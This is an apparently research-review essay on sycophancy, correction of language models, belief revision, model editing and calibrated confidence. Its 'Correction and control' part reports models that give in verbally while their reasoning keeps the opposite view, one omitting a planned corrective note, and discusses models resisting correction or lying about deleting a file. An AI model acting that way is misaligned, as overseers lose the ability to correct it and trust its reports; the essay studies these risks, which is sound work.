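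Both studies count an answer as worth accepting if it is right, whether or not anyone gave good grounds for it. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, use a better test, correcting models with evidence such as a passage from Wikipedia. Training Llama-3.1-8B only to withstand pressure made it yield 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but also made it accept evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to withstand pressure and to accept evidence helped, but it failed to improve both skills in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The untrained models also accepted the same evidence less often when the user presented it as their own claim. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 54% to 40%.

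The newest commercial models show the same link between resisting misinformation and accepting correction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models suggested answers, half of them right, from the user or from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the reliable source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. In two small open models, they then switched off 1,000 of several billion weights, chosen only to reduce sycophancy. The models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although their general abilities hardly changed.

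This supports PBT's central claim that training a model only to resist bad persuasion has a drawback. It also makes the 70B result more impressive, since that model became better at both resisting bad persuasion and accepting good persuasion. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) separate the two more directly by giving a model one reward for withstanding pressure and another for using the evidence it is given.

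### Flip-flopping in current models

Just asking "Are you sure?" now has less effect on some models than it did in 2023. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), it changed 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15% to 34%. Persistent argument is much more effective. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a mistaken user who made a new argument at every turn. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up asserting the user's false belief. These figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model never stated the correct fact.

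| | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and this one never ran out of arguments. But PBT's dialogues stopped after four turns, so its results provide little evidence about this kind of pressure.

A model's resistance also depends on what it knows. The eight models in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) almost always held on to well-known facts, but gave way more often on puzzles as the user's claim became harder to check. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern for moral judgments, where a mildly stated opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model was close to undecided than when it was certain. Both results fit the regression on the PBT model, in which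 the gap between the two probabilities determines whether the model gives way. But Huang and Zhang also found that the models most easily moved by an opposing opinion were not the ones most easily moved by a challenge that offered no alternative, so PBT's success with "Are you sure?" may not carry over to a user who states a view.

Even strong models can reject correct solutions to problems they are able to solve themselves. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) showed 13 models a student's correct solutions to engineering problems, which the student insisted were wrong. On problems a model had solved itself, it rejected the student's correct work between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the time. However, the student claimed that a professor and the answer key disagreed with the solution, which would be real evidence if true, and there was no neutral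 version of the question for comparison.

Flip-flopping seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that base models mostly kept their answers after "Are you sure?", while the released assistants gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely. Flip-flopping was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, so preference optimization can't be the only cause. Some changes are useful. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that uninformative pushback can lead a model to correct itself if it can reason before answering again.

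### Correction and control

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that PBT could make models less controllable, or "more 'stubborn'". This matters for human oversight because people need to be able to correct a system that is going wrong. But correcting a model's facts is different from giving it an instruction. A model should weigh the evidence when a person says that a file is out of date, but it should stop deleting files when the person in charge tells it to, even if it still thinks that deleting them is right. PBT trained and tested only how models respond to factual claims. Its dialogues are arguments about trivia in which nobody has the authority to give orders.

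A model that learns to resist in arguments about facts might also become more resistant to instructions. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that training models to be sycophantic lowered their refusal rate on harmful requests that came with praise or emotional pressure, by 8 points for the smallest model and by 25 and 28 points for two larger ones. Deference can evidently spread from one area to another, but this doesn't show that resistance does. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that yielding on facts shares a mechanism with flattery or with excessive validation of a user's views, so different kinds of deference may be fairly separate. The direct test would be to tell a PBT model to abandon a task while it still believed the task was correct, and see whether it complied.

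A model that follows every instruction can still be hard to control if it rejects factual corrections. Many instructions depend on facts, such as "delete only the files that are out of date". If the model misclassifies a current file as out of date and doesn't accept correction, it will delete the file. The resist-only model in DuET-PD accepted only 1.2% of corrections on safety questions, which shows how severe this problem could be. An overseer can avoid the problem by making the instruction unconditional ("don't delete anything"), but only after noticing the disagreement.

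The other warning is that a model may agree in its reply while its reasoning supports a different answer. PBT measures only the stated answer. Tang and colleagues found this mismatch in the written reasoning that some models produce before they reply. In the cases they could analyse where the model gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note.

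Other evidence suggests that models don't defer to users in order to please them. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false belief swayed models about as much when they were told that only an independent grader would see their answer as when the user would see it. Their test used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model may behave differently after a long argument with a persistent user. A model that accepts a correction only in words is in one way worse for oversight than one that openly rejects it, because its agreement gives the overseer no reason to check whether it then acts on the correction.

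## Rational belief revision and coherent confidence

A model that accepts a correction still has to work out what else the correction changes. If it learns that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* and not *Renaissance*, it should update its count of her albums but not its belief about her birthplace. It is harder to say whether it should also change its view on whether she has made a country album. Hase, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* to criticize research on model editing, which changes a trained model's weights so that it states a new or corrected fact.

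Editing a model usually means adjusting its weights slightly until it gives the new answer to one prompt. How the edit should affect its other answers is a version of the belief revision problem, which philosophers have debated for decades without settling. Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems in three groups.

Some problems with model editing are about defining its goal. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else, and the new fact isn't enough to determine which. Edits also arrive without a source. Developers want to be able to correct any belief a model has, but they also want it to doubt false claims from untrustworthy users, and the usual tests don't indicate whether an edit is a developer's correction or a user's false claim.

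Tests of belief revision are also hard to build, because the right answer can be unclear. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change a model's confidence that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. It is also unclear whether models have editable beliefs at all. A model trained on the writing of millions of people may imitate many authors with different beliefs, so it may be unclear whose belief an edit changes. Even if the model has beliefs of its own, learning to predict a fixed body of text does not train it to revise them.

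### A test against an ideal reasoner

To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world from 100,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. They linked some of the facts, so that where people studied affected their likely occupation, and generated 204 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). They trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text alone, and it memorized more than 90% of the facts.

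Because they knew exactly what the text contained, they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after reading it, and how each edit should change those beliefs. The reasoner counts how often each claim appears and treats an edit as a batch of new observations. It then updates the linked facts. For a person's occupation, the rule is

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school}) \times P(\text{school})$$

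One edit states that Grace Stone Coates studied at San Salvador University. The ideal reasoner becomes 95% confident of this, and its most likely occupation for her changes from Hollywood producer to politician, which it gives a 27% probability. The edited model learned the new university but failed to update the occupation.

The researchers created 5,000 such test cases. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the ideal reasoner's in cases where the edit should have changed the answer about a linked fact.

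| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The linked fact about the same person or thing | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about someone or something else | 91% | 90% |

So the edits worked where the researchers applied them and almost nowhere else, though it is less clear why. The model could have reached 97% before the edit by memorizing each person's occupation without learning that occupation depends on education. If so, no edit to the education could have carried over to the occupation. The model also broke basic rules of probability before it was edited, for example in how it treated a claim and its negation. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better, and they tried only one editing method. Their lasting contribution is probably the test, which lets researchers calculate how far a belief should move when evidence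 makes it more likely without proving it.

### When coherence is a fair demand

Comparing a model with an ideal reasoner assumes that standards of rationality apply to it. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask when those standards apply, focusing on coherence norms, which concern how beliefs should fit together. A logical norm forbids believing both a claim and its negation. A probabilistic norm requires someone who is 70% confident that it will rain to be 30% confident that it won't. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break these norms, whereas a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it.

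A serious objection to putting language models in the first category is that storing information isn't the same as believing it. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world. But representation isn't enough for belief, because a false belief is defective, whereas imagining something false is not a mistake. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states succeed when they predict the text, even if the text is false, so by this standard they aren't beliefs.

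Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models that have only learned to predict text, but they reply that further training can give the internal states a new function. When human raters reward truthful answers, the states that produce those answers are there partly because they help the model get things right, so they can count as beliefs. Training on text chosen for its truth, or connecting a model to the world through a camera, might have the same effect. Coherence norms then apply, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

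The reply has weaknesses. Hofweber and colleagues themselves point out that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false. Raters also reward other qualities, such as brevity and helpfulness, so truth is at most one of the model's aims. The account also depends heavily on what the developers intended. If two developers trained identical models on the same true text, one because it was true and the other by luck, the models would behave identically, but only the first would be a candidate for having beliefs.

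For the probabilistic norm to apply, a model also needs degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. A model assigns probabilities to the next token, and these are not probabilities that a claim is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and comparing the total probability of replies that agree, $A$, with the total for replies that disagree, $D$:

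$$\text{credence}(p) = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

Suppose a model gives 45% probability to replies such as "yes" and "indeed", 15% to replies such as "no", and 40% to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The definition doesn't force the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 100%, so researchers can use it to detect incoherence.

To explain why credences should add up, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The argument measures inaccuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared distances between credences and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a model gives 60% to a claim and 60% to its negation. Whichever is true, its score is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. With 50% for each, the score would be $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$, which is more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that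 incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate whichever claims are true, so anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

It is harder to say whether an incoherent model is irrational. Its original training text is full of contradictions, so its incoherence might come from faulty reasoning or from accurately reproducing that text. Hofweber and colleagues think researchers could distinguish the two explanations only by using models trained on text of known coherence.

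### Revising beliefs in conversation

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms for changing beliefs over time, such as Bayesian updating, apply to present models. They see editing as something developers do to a model, not as the model's response to evidence, and they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. They do say that an edited model ought to be coherent, but this is a weaker requirement than the Bayesian standard in the editing study, because many different sets of beliefs are coherent.

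The doubt about evidence is less convincing for a chatbot. Hofweber and colleagues count what people learn from others in conversation as evidence, and a chatbot constantly receives statements from users and documents from searches. Later research has tested how models respond to such information. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares how models change their beliefs during games with how Bayes' rule says they should. The models could update in a roughly Bayesian way, but they got worse at it as the games went on.

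*AGM-Bench* (2026) uses a different standard, the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes it as the dominant theory in the field. The theory deals with full beliefs instead of degrees of confidence, and its rules require an agent to accept new information, stay consistent and change its beliefs no more than necessary. The benchmark uses 2,400 artificial scenarios to test seven models against these rules, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

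All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically changed more than they needed to and disturbed unrelated beliefs. Over a series of revisions, they also kept using information that the scenario had withdrawn. The two reasoning models handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may do better. In the editing study, by contrast, changes didn't spread far enough. A model corrected in conversation can have both faults, giving up beliefs that the correction doesn't affect and keeping others that it should have dropped.

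### Using incoherence to detect overconfidence

In a later paper, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) make practical use of incoherence. They start from suggestibility, their term for a model's tendency to credit whatever claim it is shown when it knows little about the subject. For example, a model that has never heard of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They note that this may not be strictly irrational, since a claim's having been made can be weak evidence for it. They also compare suggestibility to sycophancy, since a model may accept a user's claim because it can't refute it.

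To test the idea, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, they added up the model's confidence in its own answer and in several rival answers. The total was higher on average for questions the model got wrong. A high total is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, and it can be computed without an answer key.

Their method, DINCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), uses this total to correct the model's confidence. The model first answers a question and generates rival answers, or distractors. It then judges each one separately. This matters because a model that sees all the candidates together can make its numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which would hide the incoherence. DINCo divides the confidence in the original answer by the total and averages the result with self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with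 the original:

$$\text{DINCo} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{confidence in the answer}}{\max(1,\ \text{total confidence})} + \text{share of samples that agree}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives 60% confidence to each of three incompatible birth years. The total is 180%, so the first year's confidence falls to 60/180, or 33%. If 4 of 10 sampled answers name that year, the final score is the average of 33% and 40%, about 37%. A total below 100% is treated as 100%, because otherwise a model that gave 20% to one year and nothing to the others would have its confidence in that year raised to 100%.

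The two halves of the formula measure different things, since the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest for only 592 of the 1,000 questions. Counting "Lewis" and "Sinclair Lewis" as rivals would lower the confidence unfairly because they are the same answer, so a second model reduces the weight of duplicates and of claims that don't contradict the original. Without this step, dividing by the total made Qwen3-8B's calibration worse than leaving its confidence alone, with an ECE of 0.36 compared with 0.24.

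Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCo with several other methods that need no training. The table shows how much DINCo lowered ECE on average relative to the next best method.

| Task | Models | Average reduction in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Four small open models | 0.099 |
| SimpleQA (harder factual questions) | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.092 |
| Biographies | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B | 0.055 |

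On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, DINCo with 10 calls to the model was better calibrated than self-consistency with 100, so the rival claims add information that more sampling doesn't provide.

The SimpleQA average combines very different results for the two models. Using DINCo instead of the answer's own probability cut GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.263 to 0.089, but Gemini's only from 0.098 to 0.088. On GPT-4.1, DINCo was also slightly worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.786 compared with 0.800. When the researchers used only the text of GPT-4.1's replies, as an ordinary user would have to, DINCo's AUROC fell to 0.605, well below the 0.750 of self-consistency. The method is therefore most useful to developers who can see token probabilities.

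Coherence also can't expose every error. A model with a firm misconception may give 95% to the wrong answer and almost nothing to the alternatives, and DINCo will have little to correct unless the sampled answers vary. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also used automatic judges to mark the answers and tested no users, so the results don't show whether people would rely on the model more sensibly if they saw these scores. LACIE's study with human readers was meant to measure that kind of reliance.

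### Training the number, and making it useful

An alternative is to train the model to state its confidence more accurately in the first place. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have a model answer a question and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. If the rating corresponds to a probability $q$, the reward is based on $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Band and colleagues applied the same type of scoring rule to a reader's forecast.

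On TriviaQA, the training cut the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63% because the training changed only the rating. Bani-Harouni and colleagues list an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.72 for LACIE, but these results aren't directly comparable, since LACIE's scores measure whether a simulated listener would accept an answer based on its phrasing.

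The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but the AUROC reached only 0.66. On commonsense questions, the ECE didn't improve. The largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters. Unlike DINCo, the method needs training questions with known answers, but it takes far less computation after training because the model produces only one short rating. However, the reward applies only to the model's own answers. It doesn't discourage the model from giving 60% confidence to a rival answer that a user suggests, so it doesn't directly address suggestibility.

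A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will help anyone decide. As the first section's example showed, a model can get a perfect ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, add that scores can also be useful despite a poor ECE. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a scorer gives 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. It separates them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25. ECE also ignores the stakes. This scorer is ideal for someone who acts at 50% confidence but of little use to someone who needs 90%, because its scores never get that high.

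Their alternative measure, EURO, starts from the confidence $\tau$ that a user needs before trusting an answer, which is the threshold $c/(b+c)$ in Stengel-Eskin's keynote:

$$\text{EURO} = \frac{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right and trusted}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong and rejected}}}{(1-\tau)\,N_{\text{right}} + \tau\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A perfect scorer gets 1. The scorer in the example gets 1 when $\tau$ is 50% and 0.9 when it is 90%. High values can be misleading because a scorer that gives 50% to everything still averages 0.75 over all thresholds, so 0.75 is the baseline in this example.

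Subramani and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. They tested it on six models, and the results for calls to software tools show that better-calibrated scores can be less useful. Standard recalibration methods reached a calibration error of 0.02 and an average EURO of 0.78, mostly by giving nearly every answer a similar score. One version of the classifier had a higher calibration error, 0.06, but also a higher EURO, 0.88, which makes it more useful for an agent that has to decide which actions to take without asking.

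### Accurate confidence and honest confidence

The classifier's score can be accurate, but it isn't a statement by the model. DINCo's score isn't either, since in the birth-year example the model stated 60% and the formula returned 37%. Honesty becomes an issue when the model states its own confidence, as in "I'm 70% sure". Honesty requires that statement to match what the model believes, while calibration requires it to match how often the model is right. An overconfident speaker is badly calibrated but still honest if they believe what they say. Someone who has learned to say "70%" on certain topics while privately feeling certain can be well calibrated but is insincere.

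Hofweber and colleagues treat it as a further coherence norm that a model's wording should match its credence, so a model should say it is certain only if its credence is very high. They leave phrases such as "I'm quite sure" out of the replies that define credence so that researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its credence. They acknowledge that this comparison is limited because their definition covers only what they call revealed belief, which shows in a model's answers. If a model could lie, its yes-or-no answers would be as unreliable as its statements of confidence, and the two might still agree perfectly.

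Even when a model isn't lying, it isn't obvious where to find its real confidence. Hase and colleagues point out that a model could express 80% confidence by giving the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or by giving 100% to "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". They don't know which, if either, reflects what the model believes. Wang and Stengel-Eskin are more cautious, and say in a footnote that when they write that a model "believes" something, this is shorthand for its ability to produce the language a person with that belief would produce.

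The difference matters for oversight because calibration is an average. If a model answers 1,000 questions with well-calibrated confidence and then lies about whether it deleted a file, the lie can change its ECE by only about 0.001. Detecting the lie would take evidence about the file, or a way to read the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on what it says.
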